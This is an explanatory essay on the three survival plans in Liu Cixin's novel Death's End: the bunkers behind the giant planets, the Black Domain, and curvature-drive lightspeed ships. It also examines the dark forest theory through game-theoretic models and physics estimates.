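# The three survival plans in Liu Cixin's Death's End

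## Why humanity expects the Solar System to be destroyed

*Death's End* (死神永生, 2010) is the last novel in a science-fiction trilogy by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, after *The Three-Body Problem* and *The Dark Forest*. Ken Liu's English translation came out in 2016. The trilogy is formally titled *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, but most readers call it *The Three-Body Problem*. The story begins in China's Cultural Revolution, when the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie contacts an alien civilization on the planet Trisolaris, and follows the consequences over centuries. For much of the third volume, Trisolaris is no longer the main danger. Humanity expects some unknown civilization to destroy the Solar System and weighs three ways to survive: shelter behind the giant planets, seal the Solar System off, or leave at the speed of light.

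### The dark forest

Humanity expects the Solar System to be destroyed because of a theory that Luo Ji, an unremarkable Chinese sociologist, works out in the second novel. Ye Wenjie once gave him two axioms for what she called cosmic sociology: survival is the primary need of civilization, and civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same (Whitman Cobb, 2021, *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*). She also told him that he would need two more ideas, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but left him to reach the conclusion himself.

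When civilization A discovers civilization B, A cannot tell whether B means well. Even if B means well, A cannot tell whether B believes the same of A, or what B thinks A thinks of B, and so on without end. This is the chain of suspicion. Two countries on Earth might resolve these doubts by talking, but a single exchange between stars can take many years.

A cannot safely ignore B, even if B is primitive, because of the technological explosion. A civilization's abilities can leap ahead in a time that is very short on the cosmic scale, so a harmless neighbour may become deadly before A's next message reaches it. Staying silent would not make A safe either, because B knows where A is, or may soon find out, and could reveal A's position to others. The safe course for A is to destroy B at once. Every other civilization can reason in the same way, so each must also hide. Luo Ji compares the universe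 to a dark forest in which every civilization is an armed hunter who keeps silent and shoots at any sign of life.

Zhang (2024), in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival*, points out that Luo Ji's theory closely resembles neorealism, the school of international relations that explains states' behavior by the structure of the international system rather than by their character. In Luo Ji's theory, too, it makes no difference whether a civilization is kind or cruel at home.

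### Deterrence and its failure

Luo Ji first tests the theory. He broadcasts the position of a star unconnected to Earth or Trisolaris, hibernates for two centuries, and learns after waking that something has destroyed it. By then a Trisolaran invasion fleet is on its way to Earth, and a single Trisolaran probe, a small and almost indestructible "droplet", has wrecked the human space fleet. Luo Ji threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris as well, and the invaders turn aside.

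The threat is suicidal because the broadcast would also reveal Earth's location. A plot summary, iiab.live's *Death's End*, gives two reasons: Trisolaris is only about 4.5 light years from the Sun, and the two worlds have already exchanged messages that a listener could use to work out one world's position relative to the other. Each side can therefore destroy both, much as in the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

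The peace lasts about sixty years, and Earth grows rich on Trisolaran science. One person, the Swordholder (执剑人), holds the switch for the broadcast, which by now uses gravitational waves. SuperSummary's study guide *Death's End* lists three antennas on Earth and a fourth on the starship *Gravity*. Droplets hidden in the Solar System could reach the antennas on Earth so quickly that the Swordholder would have about ten minutes to act. Humanity could have built more ships like *Gravity*, but they were expensive, and people feared that a crew might broadcast on its own.

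Deterrence then works only if Trisolaris believes that the Swordholder would carry out the threat. Luo Ji is believable, but the public comes to regard him as the murderer of whatever worlds circled his test star, and elects Cheng Xin in his place. *Death's End* (Liu, 2016) introduces her as a young aerospace engineer of our own century, working under Thomas Wade, the cold chief of an intelligence agency. Hibernation has brought both of them into this later age. The Trisolarans estimate each candidate's "degree of deterrence", which Zhang gives as about 90 per cent for Luo Ji, 10 per cent for Cheng Xin and 100 per cent for Wade.

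The Trisolarans attack within moments of the handover. Cheng Xin cannot bring herself to end human history and throws the switch away, a decision many Chinese readers despise her for. The droplets destroy the three antennas on Earth, and the Trisolarans begin to herd humanity into Australia.

*Gravity* survives in deep space, where it has been chasing *Blue Space*, a fugitive human warship. The crew of *Blue Space* disables the attacking droplets and then captures *Gravity*. When the two crews learn what has happened at home, they vote on whether to broadcast the position of Trisolaris. Two thirds are in favour, and they send the broadcast. The Trisolarans abandon the invasion because the Solar System is now as doomed as their own world.

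### The photoid

Some people on Earth still hope the theory is wrong and argue that the loss of Luo Ji's test star was a coincidence. Three years and ten months after the broadcast, a photoid (光粒), a small projectile travelling close to the speed of light, hits one of the three suns of Trisolaris. The star explodes and kills everything on the planet.

The strike on Trisolaris came less than four years after the broadcast. Neither the broadcast nor the photoid could travel faster than light, so their two journeys together covered less than four light years, which is less than the distance from Trisolaris to the Sun. According to SuperSummary, analysts in the novel conclude that the photoid came from a ship that happened to be nearby, not from another star system. This increases the danger to the Solar System, because a strike need not wait for the news to reach a distant star and a projectile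 to travel back.

A nearby launch also leaves less warning time. Humanity builds a ring of observation posts to detect the radiation of an approaching photoid, which arrives slightly before the photoid itself. If the photoid travels a distance *d* at speed *v*, its light arrives earlier by *d*/*v* − *d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, so the warning time is proportional to the distance. At 99.9 per cent of lightspeed (a figure chosen only to show the scale), a launch from ten light years away would give a little under four days' warning, and one from a tenth of a light year away would give less than an hour.

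Sophon, the android through which Trisolaris deals with Earth, explains the attack on Trisolaris to Cheng Xin and Luo Ji. She says such strikes require little thought and only a small weapon that takes few resources. She suspects Trisolaris was struck so soon because it looked advanced and therefore dangerous. Earth may have longer, but nobody can tell how long. Humanity prepares for a photoid aimed at the Sun, but the weapon that eventually comes is a two-dimensional foil.

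### Does the argument hold?

Within the story, the destruction of two stars confirms the dark forest theory, but the reasoning behind the theory is less secure. Noahpinion, in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that Luo Ji relies on the unstated assumption that civilizations are naturally hidden from one another. If they could see each other from afar anyway, keeping quiet would protect nobody and a broadcast would add little to the danger. Liu is free to stipulate in his fiction that civilizations are hidden.

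Changkun Ou (2026), in *Dark Forest Theory*, rebuilds the argument as a game and checks the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The two axioms turn out to be insufficient on their own. Two civilizations can both put survival first, in a finite universe, and still live in peace if they can verify each other's intentions, or if some authority punishes attackers. The same goes if defence is much easier than attack, or if messages travel fast enough for each side to answer the other's treachery in later rounds. Ou therefore adds five conditions:

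- no authority in the universe can enforce an agreement;
- nobody can verify anyone else's intentions, because a hostile civilization can send the same friendly message as a peaceful one (Liu's chain of suspicion);
- no message travels faster than light, so checking on a neighbour takes extremely long;
- a civilization's technology may leap ahead within a single exchange of messages (Liu's technological explosion);
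- a first strike can, in some circumstances, improve the striker's own chance of survival.

These premises support the advice to hide. Broadcasting raises the chance that someone finds you, and being found raises the chance of extinction. Multiplying those two increases by the loss from extinction gives the expected loss from broadcasting. Hiding is better whenever that expected loss exceeds the benefits of contact plus the drawbacks of concealment. Because extinction is an enormous loss, even a slight increase in danger is enough to justify hiding.

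The advice to strike first is shakier. Let *q* be the probability that a strike succeeds, *r* the probability that the other side strikes, *M* the loss from extinction and *K* the cost of a strike. Waiting then carries an expected loss of *rqM*. Attacking carries (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*, since a failed strike reveals the attacker and invites a return blow. Attack is the better choice only when

*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

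If strikes succeed nine times in ten and take almost no resources, a civilization should attack once it estimates its risk of being attacked at more than about one in ten. If strikes succeed three times in ten, the threshold is seven in ten. Below the threshold, the chain of suspicion stops. If all civilizations share the same threshold, fearing that the other side is afraid gives none of them a new reason to attack.

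Mutual restraint can therefore be stable, and it is better for both sides. Whether it is also safer depends on *q*, the success rate of a strike, and π, the probability that the other side will strike regardless of what one does. Ou finds that striking is safer when *q* > (1 − π)/2, which for π = 0.1 means a success rate above 45 per cent. Strikes in Liu's universe seem to be well above this threshold, since a star cannot move out of the way and both of the stars whose positions are broadcast are destroyed.

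Ou's simulations give more mixed results. In one, civilizations inherit their strategies, and striking mostly dies out. In the other, they grow, learn from what they see and decide by the formulas above. Peaceful civilizations in this second simulation attack 68 per cent of the neighbours they find that are no more than a fifth of their size, 1 per cent of those that are equal in size and none that are larger. This depends on strikes using almost none of a strong civilization's resources. When Ou makes a strike use a hundred times more, the median share of discovered civilizations that come under attack falls from 36 per cent to 1 per cent. Ou chose the settings, and the results prove nothing about the real universe, but they match the pattern Sophon describes, and humanity is one of the small civilizations.

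An attacker also has to consider who else may be watching. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) describes an agent that has located another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive for as long as it can, but it never knows whether it has found all its neighbours.

Dam chose an example that favours striking. The neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack in every later step. The agent survives a quiet step with probability 0.9, each attack kills it with probability 0.99, and its own strike succeeds with probability 0.9. Out of three steps, the agent can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does neither, so it should strike if nobody else exists.

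But a third party that the agent has never observed might destroy the aggressor before it can attack, then help the agent if the agent has held back and turn on the agent if it has struck. In that case, striking can lose the agent nearly 0.9 steps, compared with the 0.722 it gained before. Striking is therefore better under every belief about the unobserved agents only if the probability that one of them acts is at most 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445. With six later steps instead of two, the threshold is 0.398, and with two hundred it is 0.039.

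Striking may still be right above the threshold, but that depends on what the agent believes the strangers would do. Dam proves that the threshold is below one half for every course of action, except where the agent knows that all the alternatives would destroy it. Dam does not recommend a course. Ou's main theorem assumes that the players are known, so this difficulty does not arise there.

*Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses several games, including a survival game and a deterrence game. According to Dam, in some of these games an outsider destroys a civilization the instant its position becomes known. This is enough to model the standoff between Earth and Trisolaris, but it leaves out the delay between exposure and attack, which is all humanity has left to work with after the broadcast.

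### What an exposed target can do

Ou and Dam both ask whether a civilization should strike, not how a target should protect itself. Humanity is only a target, because it has not located the civilizations it fears and could not hurt them if it had. It does not need the full theory, since the Solar System would be in danger even if only a few civilizations failed to show restraint. In Ou's model, the risk to a detected civilization grows with the number of potential attackers. If a hundred listeners each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of destroying an exposed star, the star would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Dam's unseen witnesses might make some of those listeners hesitate, but all of them would have to, and the destruction of Trisolaris shows that at least one did not.

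Humanity considers three plans. The Bunker Project (掩体计划) would move people into space cities behind the giant planets, which would shield them when the Sun explodes. The Black Domain Plan (黑域计划) would lower the speed of light around the Solar System until nothing could leave it. This would serve as a cosmic safety notice (宇宙安全声明), showing any observer that the people inside can never threaten anyone. The third plan is to build lightspeed ships so that at least some people can escape before the strike arrives. The ships would use curvature propulsion (曲率驱动), which changes the curvature of space behind a ship.

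## The Bunker Project

The Bunker Project grew out of the destruction of Trisolaris. The destroyed star resembled the Sun, and astronomers on Earth had recorded the whole event, so they could model what a photoid strike would do to the Solar System. In the model, Mercury and Venus evaporate. Earth stays round but loses its outermost 500 kilometres, and Mars loses about 100. Gas from the explosion then slows the remains of the inner planets until they fall into what is left of the Sun.

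The outer planets suffer much less damage, because the force of the blast weakens with the square of the distance. Jupiter is a little over five times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so each square metre of it receives roughly a twenty-seventh of the force. Its surface churns, but the planet and its moons survive. Saturn, Uranus and Neptune suffer hardly any damage. The planners reasoned that if a giant planet can survive, a city sheltered behind it can too.

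The Trisolarans' own fate gave this idea some support. In *Remembrance of Earth's Past feats, power & lore discussion thread*, the forum user Stocking Anarchy quotes a passage from the English translation in which a few lucky ships were safe because they were behind the system's other two suns when the third exploded.

### The design

The planners thought a strike might come in 100 to 150 years if humanity was lucky and in 10 to 30 if it was not. They settled on a seventy-year schedule. They expected the population to shrink to 600 to 800 million by the end of it, and planned fifty space cities for about fifteen million people each. Building mines and factories around the giant planets would take twenty years and building the cities would take sixty, with the two phases overlapping by ten. If the pessimistic forecast was right, the strike would come before most of the cities were finished.

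Under the plan, people would go on living in the cities after the Sun's death. Each city would have an artificial sun powered by nuclear fusion and fueled by the spiral cloud of gas left by the Sun. The cities would burn this fuel at about a billionth of the Sun's rate, and the planners even considered the loss of the Sun progress because the Sun wasted so much fuel. Water would come from the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. Once the cloud had settled, the cities could leave their planets, and the Solar System could support ten billion people.

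The planners thought a second strike was unlikely because distant observers would see a dead star and conclude that nobody was left. This is one of the weaker parts of the plan. Anyone passing close by would notice billions of people mining the cloud under artificial suns, and the attack on Trisolaris had probably come from a passing ship.

### Staying in the shadow

The cities had to circle the Sun in step with their planet, always on its far side. If they orbited the planet like moons, they would regularly swing out of its shadow. The natural place for them was the balance point L2, where the combined gravity of the Sun and the planet keeps an object in step using little fuel. The planners chose L2 at first, then rejected it as too far from the planet to give enough protection.

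A rough estimate shows why. It uses the real dimensions of the Sun and Jupiter, not figures from the novel. Jupiter's full shadow is a cone of length

*dr*/(*R* − *r*),

where *d* is Jupiter's distance from the Sun (778 million km), *r* is Jupiter's radius (71,500 km) and *R* is the Sun's radius (696,000 km). This gives about 89 million km. L2 lies about 53 million km behind Jupiter, where the full shadow is still some 58,000 km wide, so a city there stays shaded under the ordinary Sun.

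As the Sun explodes, it becomes a larger light source, which shortens Jupiter's shadow cone. Once the glowing gas has swollen to about 1.6 times the Sun's present radius, the cone no longer reaches L2 and the city loses its cover. A city only one million km behind Jupiter would stay covered until the gas had swollen to about eighty times the Sun's present radius, almost as far as Mercury's orbit. After that, its safety would depend on how much the gas had thinned out, and gas, unlike light, can flow around the planet.

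Staying close would take a lot of thrust, however. Jupiter's gravity one million km behind the planet is a little over 1 per cent of the gravity at Earth's surface, and the city's engines would have to cancel it continuously. A day of that thrust would bring a drifting ship to about 11 km per second, roughly the speed needed to escape from Earth.

In the novel, too, the cities need a great deal of energy to hold their position in Jupiter's shadow. One proposal is to let them orbit Jupiter as satellites and move them into the shadow only when an alarm sounds, but no city will risk this until the warning system has proved reliable. Their caution is reasonable, because a nearby launch would leave little warning.

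### The test

In year 8 of the Broadcast Era, engineers tested the idea on a small scale at a balance point between the Sun and Earth. The era begins with the broadcast of Trisolaris's position. A bomb stood in for the Sun and meteoroids for the planets. According to a line that Stocking Anarchy quotes, the bomb was a hydrogen bomb of about 300 megatons. Cheng Xin volunteered to wait in a ship behind the meteoroid that represented Jupiter, and she survived unharmed.

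The result was encouraging about the shelters, but a bomb cannot reproduce a star's worth of gas pouring past a planet. The engineers also had not tested whether an attacker would choose to blow up the Sun. Humanity's chance of survival was roughly *p* × *s*, where *p* is the probability that the attacker uses a photoid and *s* is the probability that the shelters then hold.

### Why the plan won

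Preparations for the Bunker Project were already under way when Cheng Xin and her friend AA worked out the first of the hints that led to the other two plans. The planners had compared the project with much weaker alternatives. Existing starships could carry at most a thousandth of the population, and they would probably run out of fuel or lose life support before finding a habitable planet. Unshielded cities would be safe only at sixty times Earth's distance from the Sun, where there is little to build with.

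Fairness mattered to the planners as much as engineering. They believed that saving only a small minority would violate basic human values and could bring down society. The bunkers had room for everyone, and the fleet already knew how to build space cities. When the other plans appeared, the bunkers still looked attractive for these reasons, and because they required neither exile nor permanent confinement. Lightspeed ships would be only for those who could get aboard, and the Black Domain, as Liu describes it, would hold back technology as well as shut everyone in.

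Many people feared that the project's cost would lead to another Great Ravine, the long economic and social collapse that an earlier defence effort had ended in. The planners therefore took their materials from the moons and rings of the giant planets rather than from Earth. They expected the work to help Earth's economy eventually, and AA, who ran Cheng Xin's construction company, the Halo Group, saw almost unlimited business in it.

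Kaminski (2021) places Liu's trilogy among recent stories in which people move into space to survive rather than to found colonies. The bunkers are built for survival, although a plan that ends with ten billion people also has some of the expansion found in older stories.

### The Bunker World

Cheng Xin went into hibernation soon after the test. She woke about sixty years later, in year 11 of the Bunker Era, to a finished world. Moegirlpedia, a Chinese fan encyclopedia, counts 64 large cities and nearly a hundred medium-sized and small ones. The builders had exceeded the plan for large cities by fourteen:

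| Planet | Large cities planned | Large cities in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter | 20 | 26 |
| Saturn | 20 | 26 |
| Uranus | 6 | 4 |
| Neptune | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 64 |

Asia I, one of the oldest cities, was a spinning cylinder 30 km long and 7 km across. Twenty million people once lived on its 659 square kilometres, about 30,000 per square kilometre. By year 11, more than half had moved to newer cities, leaving nine million. North America I, a sphere 40 km across, had the largest population, at twenty million. Europe IV was the richest and least populous city, with 4.5 million residents, who had swimming pools and sailed yachts on an artificial sea. At Neptune, four cities had docked end to end to form one 200 km long, and they could separate if an alarm sounded.

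Technology had gone backwards in some ways. Clothes no longer cleaned themselves, and to Cheng Xin the place felt closer to her own century than to the one she had left. The builders had placed the cities where they would be sheltered if the Sun exploded, but the cities had little protection against anything else. A single antimatter bullet fired at the ground could tear one open.

### The foil

The strike came in year 67 of the Bunker Era. A year earlier, as Liu tells it, observers had detected an alien ship about a light year from the Sun. It launched something towards the Solar System and moved on. The object slowed down as it approached, which a photoid would not do. Two human ships, *Revelation* and *Alaska*, went to meet it and found what looked like a slip of paper. It passed through solid matter, and nobody could touch it. (Fandom, a fan wiki, lists two such weapons, one in each year.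 The story needs only one, since an object launched from a light year away at close to lightspeed takes about a year to arrive.)

The slip was a two-dimensional foil (二向箔), a piece of space with length and width but no thickness. A protective field kept it apart from ordinary space. When the field evaporated, the foil touched the surrounding space, which began to fall into the plane as one of its three dimensions curled up to a subatomic size. The plane grew as more space fell in. A small ship with two people aboard fell in first. *Revelation* ran its engines at full power but could not escape.

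Aboard *Revelation*, the physicist Bai Ice calculated that escape required travelling at the speed of light, and checked the result four times. Human warships had reached at most 15 per cent of that speed, after a year of acceleration.

The Solar System out to the Kuiper Belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, would collapse within eight to ten days. Anything slower than light would eventually fall with the space around it. This included ships faster than the edge of the collapse, which would average only about 3 per cent of lightspeed if it covered that distance in nine days.

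The bunkers were meant to shield people from an explosion by keeping a planet in between, but the foil produced no blast. It flattened the space that contained both the planets and the cities behind them. Neptune and Saturn became discs of concentric rings. In less than ten minutes, the space city Europe VI became a life-size drawing of itself, with every atom laid out flat. Moving to another hiding place nearby would have gained a few days at most. Everyone in the Solar System died except Cheng Xin and AA, who escaped on the ship *Halo*.

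### What the planners could have known

Singer, an alien whose work is to find and destroy dangerous worlds, first reaches for a photoid. Then he notices that the Solar System, unlike that of Trisolaris, has "blind corners" where something might survive, and he asks his superior for a foil instead. The passage that Stocking Anarchy quotes does not mention the bunker cities, and the giant planets themselves seem to have been enough. If so, Singer would have chosen the foil even if the bunkers had never been built. The Bunker Project depended on a photoid leaving safe places behind the giant planets, and Singer decided against the photoid for the same reason.

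Nobody on Earth had heard of Singer, but humans knew the dark forest theory and might have foreseen this from it. By its logic, hundreds of millions of survivors with fusion power would still be a threat.

A small extension of Ou's game makes the point more exact. Suppose a photoid succeeds with probability *q*₁ and a more thorough weapon with probability *q*₂, at costs *K*₁ and *K*₂. Let *h* be the chance that survivors one day strike back successfully, and *M* the attacker's loss if they do. The thorough weapon is the better choice when

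(*q*₂ − *q*₁)*hM* > *K*₂ − *K*₁.

Because *M* is the attacker's own extinction, even a slight chance of survivors can justify spending far more resources on an attack. Shelters lower *q*₁, so the better they work against a photoid, the more reason the attacker has to use a different weapon. An attacker would also have had a fair chance of noticing the shelters, because the cities' thrusters shone like small blue suns and a ship near enough to launch a photoid at close range could also have observed them.

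Humanity also had more direct hints. The crews of *Blue Space* and *Gravity* had seen four-dimensional space collapse into three dimensions, so people knew that space could lose a dimension. The fairy tales contained a warning about the foil, but no one had deciphered it.

The planners had a better case than SuperSummary's guide to Liu allows. The guide blames hubris, because people assumed that the one kind of strike they had witnessed was the only kind possible. This is partly right, but Luo Ji's test star had also died by photoid, according to Fandom, so both known strikes had used the same weapon. Sophon, the planners' best-informed witness, had led them to expect a casual attacker, and an attacker with a weapon that takes few resources and usually works has little reason to study the target's planets. Engineers also could not design a shelter against a weapon that nobody could describe.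 People had seen space lose a dimension, but they did not know that someone could package the effect and throw it at a star.

Still, two cases are little evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate from a few results, gives a three-in-four chance that a third strike would resemble the first two. Even that is too high, because it assumes the targets are alike, and the Trisolaran system had no giant planets to hide behind. Sophon's account was also less reassuring than it sounded, because she did not specify which weapons attackers can use with little effort. Singer regards the foil as an ordinary object, and his superior approves its use in two words.

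Given what they knew, the planners were right to build the bunkers. But they had much less reason to treat *p* as close to one, and each additional city behind Jupiter improved only *s*. A defence against an unknown weapon had to either get people out of the Solar System or give attackers no reason to strike it.

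## The Black Domain Plan and the lightspeed ships

Luo Ji was the first to ask whether humanity could give attackers a reason to leave the Solar System alone. Three days after people on Earth saw the star of Trisolaris explode, he and Cheng Xin had tea with Sophon. He reasoned that attackers fire at worlds that may become dangerous, so they might spare one that could prove itself harmless. When he questioned Sophon, she revealed that such a proof, the cosmic safety notice, was possible, but she would not explain how to make one. According to SuperSummary's guide to Liu, the Trisolarans did not want to help humanity or give it technology it might use for revenge.

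People suggested returning to farming, hiding their technology or broadcasting a message to the universe. None of this would convince a suspicious observer that humanity was harmless, because anyone can send a friendly message and a farming society could build rockets again. The method for creating a Black Domain came from a human living among the Trisolarans, who also revealed how to build lightspeed ships.

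### The fairy tales

Yun Tianming had been at university with Cheng Xin. When he was dying of lung cancer, her agency chose him to spy on the approaching Trisolaran fleet. The probe could carry only half a kilogram, so the agency sent his brain. The probe went off course, and people on Earth assumed he was lost, but the Trisolarans found the brain and rebuilt his body.

In year 7 of the Broadcast Era, the Trisolarans allowed Yun Tianming one conversation with Cheng Xin over a live link. She sat alone in a small ship between Earth and the Sun, with no recording device. A yellow light came on when she asked about anything sensitive, and a red one would have meant that the ship was about to explode. He therefore told her three fairy tales, pretending they had shared them as children. According to Moegirlpedia, the Trisolaran monitors let the meeting run four minutes over so he could finish.

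In the tales, a painter called Needle-Eye kills the royal family of the Storyless Kingdom by painting them into pictures. Princess Dewdrop survives under an umbrella that protects her only while someone keeps it spinning. She crosses a sea of ravenous fish, using bubbles from a special soap to make them drowsy, and finds her brother, Prince Deep Water. Needle-Eye cannot paint him because he defies perspective, looking the same size from any distance. The soap, the fish and the painter's teacher all come from a place called He'ershingenmosiken.

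A committee tried to interpret the stories and failed. A literature scholar thought them too ambiguous to decipher, and each faction found support in them for the plan it already preferred. Then AA decided to take a bath with a bar of soap, which by then she could get only from a museum. She asked Cheng Xin to fold a paper boat. AA put a piece of soap in a hole at the stern, and the boat glided away. Soap weakens the surface tension of the water behind the boat, and the stronger tension in front pulls it forward. Both women saw that a spaceship might move the same way if it could flatten the space behind it. They kept quiet in case the Trisolarans were listening.

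Moegirlpedia calls this a double-layer metaphor, in which the story points to an everyday object that in turn points to the technology. A second image in the tales supports the first. The painters must press their curled paper flat with obsidian before they can use it.

The committee made quick progress with this method. The prince's constant size resembles the speed of light, which is the same for every observer. Together with the umbrella, it suggested lowering that speed. Nobody knew what this would achieve until a linguist's girlfriend recognized the strange place name as two Norwegian ones, Mount Helseggen and the island of Mosken. A whirlpool that boats cannot leave lies between them. Edgar Allan Poe made it famous in "A Descent into the Maelström", but his works were lost in the Great Ravine, according to *Deaths End*, a collection of excerpts from the English translation. The whirlpool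 stood for a black hole. If light became slow enough, neither it nor anything else could leave the Solar System.

The committee never deciphered the paintings. It looked for ordinary objects that behaved like some unknown technology, but the paintings described the two-dimensional foil almost literally. The crew of *Revelation* understood this only as they fell into the plane. In hindsight, the tale also hinted at a way out, because the one person Needle-Eye could not paint was the prince who stood for the speed of light.

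### Why a sealed system threatens no one

Liu's planners based their target for the speed of light on the third cosmic velocity, 16.7 km per second, which a spacecraft launched from Earth needs to leave the Solar System. If light travelled more slowly than that, they reasoned, it could not escape the Sun's gravity, and the Solar System would become a black hole. In the words of *Death's End*, it would be "completely safe—as far as the rest of the universe was concerned."

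The Black Domain avoids the chain of suspicion because the people inside cannot get out, so an observer doesn't have to guess whether they are hostile. In Ou's game, attacking makes sense only when the risk of being attacked exceeds a certain level, and a sealed civilization poses no such risk. Survivors of a strike could not retaliate either, so an attacker has no reason to choose a more thorough weapon, as it might against the bunkers.

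Whitman Cobb compares the notice to what political scientists call costly signaling, in which a state shows that it means well by giving up something valuable. Humanity would give up all future contact with the universe. She distinguishes this from unilateral disarmament because the Black Domain would protect the people who disarmed, whereas if the United States, Russia or China gave up its weapons in space, the others could attack it. In Liu's story, the change in the speed of light at the boundary would also destroy an incoming photoid. Whitman Cobb concludes that a real equivalent would have to "defang and defend" at the same time.

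Her plot summary is less reliable. She describes a series of black holes around the Solar System and credits the Trisolarans with trying to pass on the idea, but Sophon refused to explain it and Yun Tianming had to smuggle it past them. The comparison with costly signaling also understates the plan's strength. An ordinary costly signal works because a hostile state would be unwilling to send it. Even a hostile civilization would be harmless after creating a Black Domain, provided it could never undo the change.

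### Does 16.7 km per second work?

The following estimate is this reference's own and uses Newton's laws and the real Solar System. The third cosmic velocity is a launch speed measured from Earth, and it includes a large hidden contribution from Earth's own motion. Something starting from rest at Earth's distance from the Sun would need 42.1 km per second to escape. The Sun's pull weakens with distance, so light with speed *v* cannot escape from anywhere closer than

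*R* = 2*GM*/*v*²,

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* here is the Sun's mass. For 16.7 km per second, *R* is about 6.4 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. This takes in Jupiter but not Saturn.

| Planet | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Speed needed to escape the Sun (km/s) | Orbital speed (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.0 | 42.1 | 29.8 |
| Mars | 1.5 | 34.1 | 24.1 |
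| Jupiter | 5.2 | 18.5 | 13.1 |
| Saturn | 9.6 | 13.6 | 9.7 |
| Neptune | 30.1 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

Light could still leave from Saturn, and so could a ship travelling at 14 km per second. Once outside the slow region, the ship could accelerate freely, making the safety notice worthless. Sealing everything within fifty times Earth's distance from the Sun would require slowing light to about 6 km per second.

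Earth already orbits the Sun at 29.8 km per second, faster than the reduced speed of light. Choosing a different limit does not help, because the speed of a circular orbit is always the escape speed at that distance divided by √2. Any planet in the inner half of the sealed region would therefore have to move faster than light.

General relativity makes the problem worse. Reiss and Feng (2025) note in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* that the closest stable circular orbit around a non-spinning black hole has three times the radius of the horizon. For this black hole, that would be about as far out as Uranus. Earth would be inside the horizon and would fall towards the centre.

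Liu's figure therefore would not produce the result the planners want. His Black Domain cannot be an ordinary black hole, and he does not really treat it as one. Late in the novel, a black domain spreads around another star, and Yun Tianming and AA live out their lives on a planet inside it. Cheng Xin is in orbit above them when light slows down, which leaves her ship travelling at almost the new speed limit. Moving that fast slows time aboard. She hibernates for sixteen days while, in Liu's account, 18,903,729 years pass on the ground, a ratio of about 430 million to one. By the same rule, Earth's motion should cause trouble in a Black Domain, but Liu applies the rule only to the ship.

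This doesn't undermine the plot, because humanity never builds a Black Domain around the Sun. Nor does it undermine the strategic argument, which needs only a region where people can live but that nobody can leave. Readers have to accept such a region as an invention, not as a consequence of gravity.

### What the residents would give up

Besides confining humanity, the Black Domain would slow communication and computing. Light inside it would travel at 16.7 km per second, about 18,000 times slower than normal. Sunlight would take 104 days to reach Earth instead of eight minutes, and a message to the other side of the world would take twenty minutes. A signal would need almost two microseconds to cross a three-centimetre computer chip. If each step of a calculation had to wait for that signal, the chip would manage about half a million steps per second, which is below the clock rate of a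 home computer from the late 1970s.

The fairy tales foreshadow this life. When the fish close the sea around the Storyless Kingdom, trade stops, cities shrink to small towns and ranches, and people gradually stop wanting anything different.

Humanity split over whether the Black Domain was acceptable. One faction believed safety lay in expanding to new worlds. It supported the bunkers and feared the Black Domain would be a trap. Its opponents remembered *Bronze Age*, a warship that had fled the Solar System and survived by attacking another human ship. They thought people would lose their humanity in deep space, and they preferred to be shut inside the Black Domain.

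Research on the Black Domain took place at Lightspeed II, a space city that was already a ghost town when Cheng Xin visited it in year 11 of the Bunker Era. Scientists there had made a stable microscopic black hole and injected it into Leda, a small moon of Jupiter. Six years into the project its leader, Gao Way, who had become obsessed with the black hole, got past the safety barriers, drifted too close and fell in. Cheng Xin could still see his outline, apparently falling. (Fandom's *Timeline* puts his death in year 12, which cannot be right if she saw him in year 11.)

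Real black holes have a similar effect. In the equations that Reiss and Feng use, a clock held at distance *r* from a black hole with horizon radius *R* runs slow by a factor of

1/√(1 − *R*/*r*).

At a radius 1 per cent larger than a black hole's horizon, a stationary clock runs about 10 times slower than a distant observer's clock. This factor grows without limit closer to the horizon, so the distant observer never sees anything cross it. But making one tiny black hole did not show the scientists how to slow light across a whole planetary system.

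### Curvature propulsion

The lightspeed ships also depended on changing space. In Liu's account, space is slightly curved everywhere. If a ship could "iron flat the space behind it", the more strongly curved space ahead would pull it forward, as the water pulls AA's paper boat. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, suggests that this may be a version of the Alcubierre drive, a real theoretical proposal in which space contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it. The resemblance is only partial, because Alcubierre's drive is meant to exceed the speed of light and Liu's ships only reach it.

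Reiss and Feng show how much time and distance Liu's invention saves. They avoid new physics and limit their ships to an acceleration of 10 m/s², roughly the pull of gravity on Earth. Such a ship travels for about ten years of its own time, and covers about 10,000 light years, before it is fast enough for its clocks to run 10,000 times slower than those outside. Cheng Xin and AA eventually travel 286 light years in 52 hours of their own time.

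Curvature propulsion has one serious drawback. The ship leaves a trail (航迹) of permanently altered space, just as the boat leaves a film of soap on the water.

### The false alarm and the ban

The lightspeed plan was unpopular even before anyone knew about trails. People associated it with Escapism, the idea that some should flee and leave the rest to die. In year 8 of the Broadcast Era, an alarm went out that a dark-forest strike was coming. Cheng Xin and AA hurried to a spaceport, where some ships took off without waiting for people to get clear. Their engines melted the ground, killed everyone nearby and left other ships unable to move. AA wanted to escape, but Cheng Xin refused to go. A second report then confirmed that there was no strike.

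The public had seen how easily the rich and powerful could leave in an emergency, and lightspeed ships would make the inequality worse. Opposition to the research became intense.

The cause of the alarm did even more damage. Two days earlier, a scientist and an officer at one of the thirty-five observation posts around the Solar System had noticed something like a soap bubble near Trisolaris. They found a larger one where the second Trisolaran fleet had gone to lightspeed. The fleet had first travelled far from home to hide its origin, but the bubbles were trails that anyone could see, and they marked the Trisolarans as an advanced and dangerous civilization. International law soon banned researching or building lightspeed ships.

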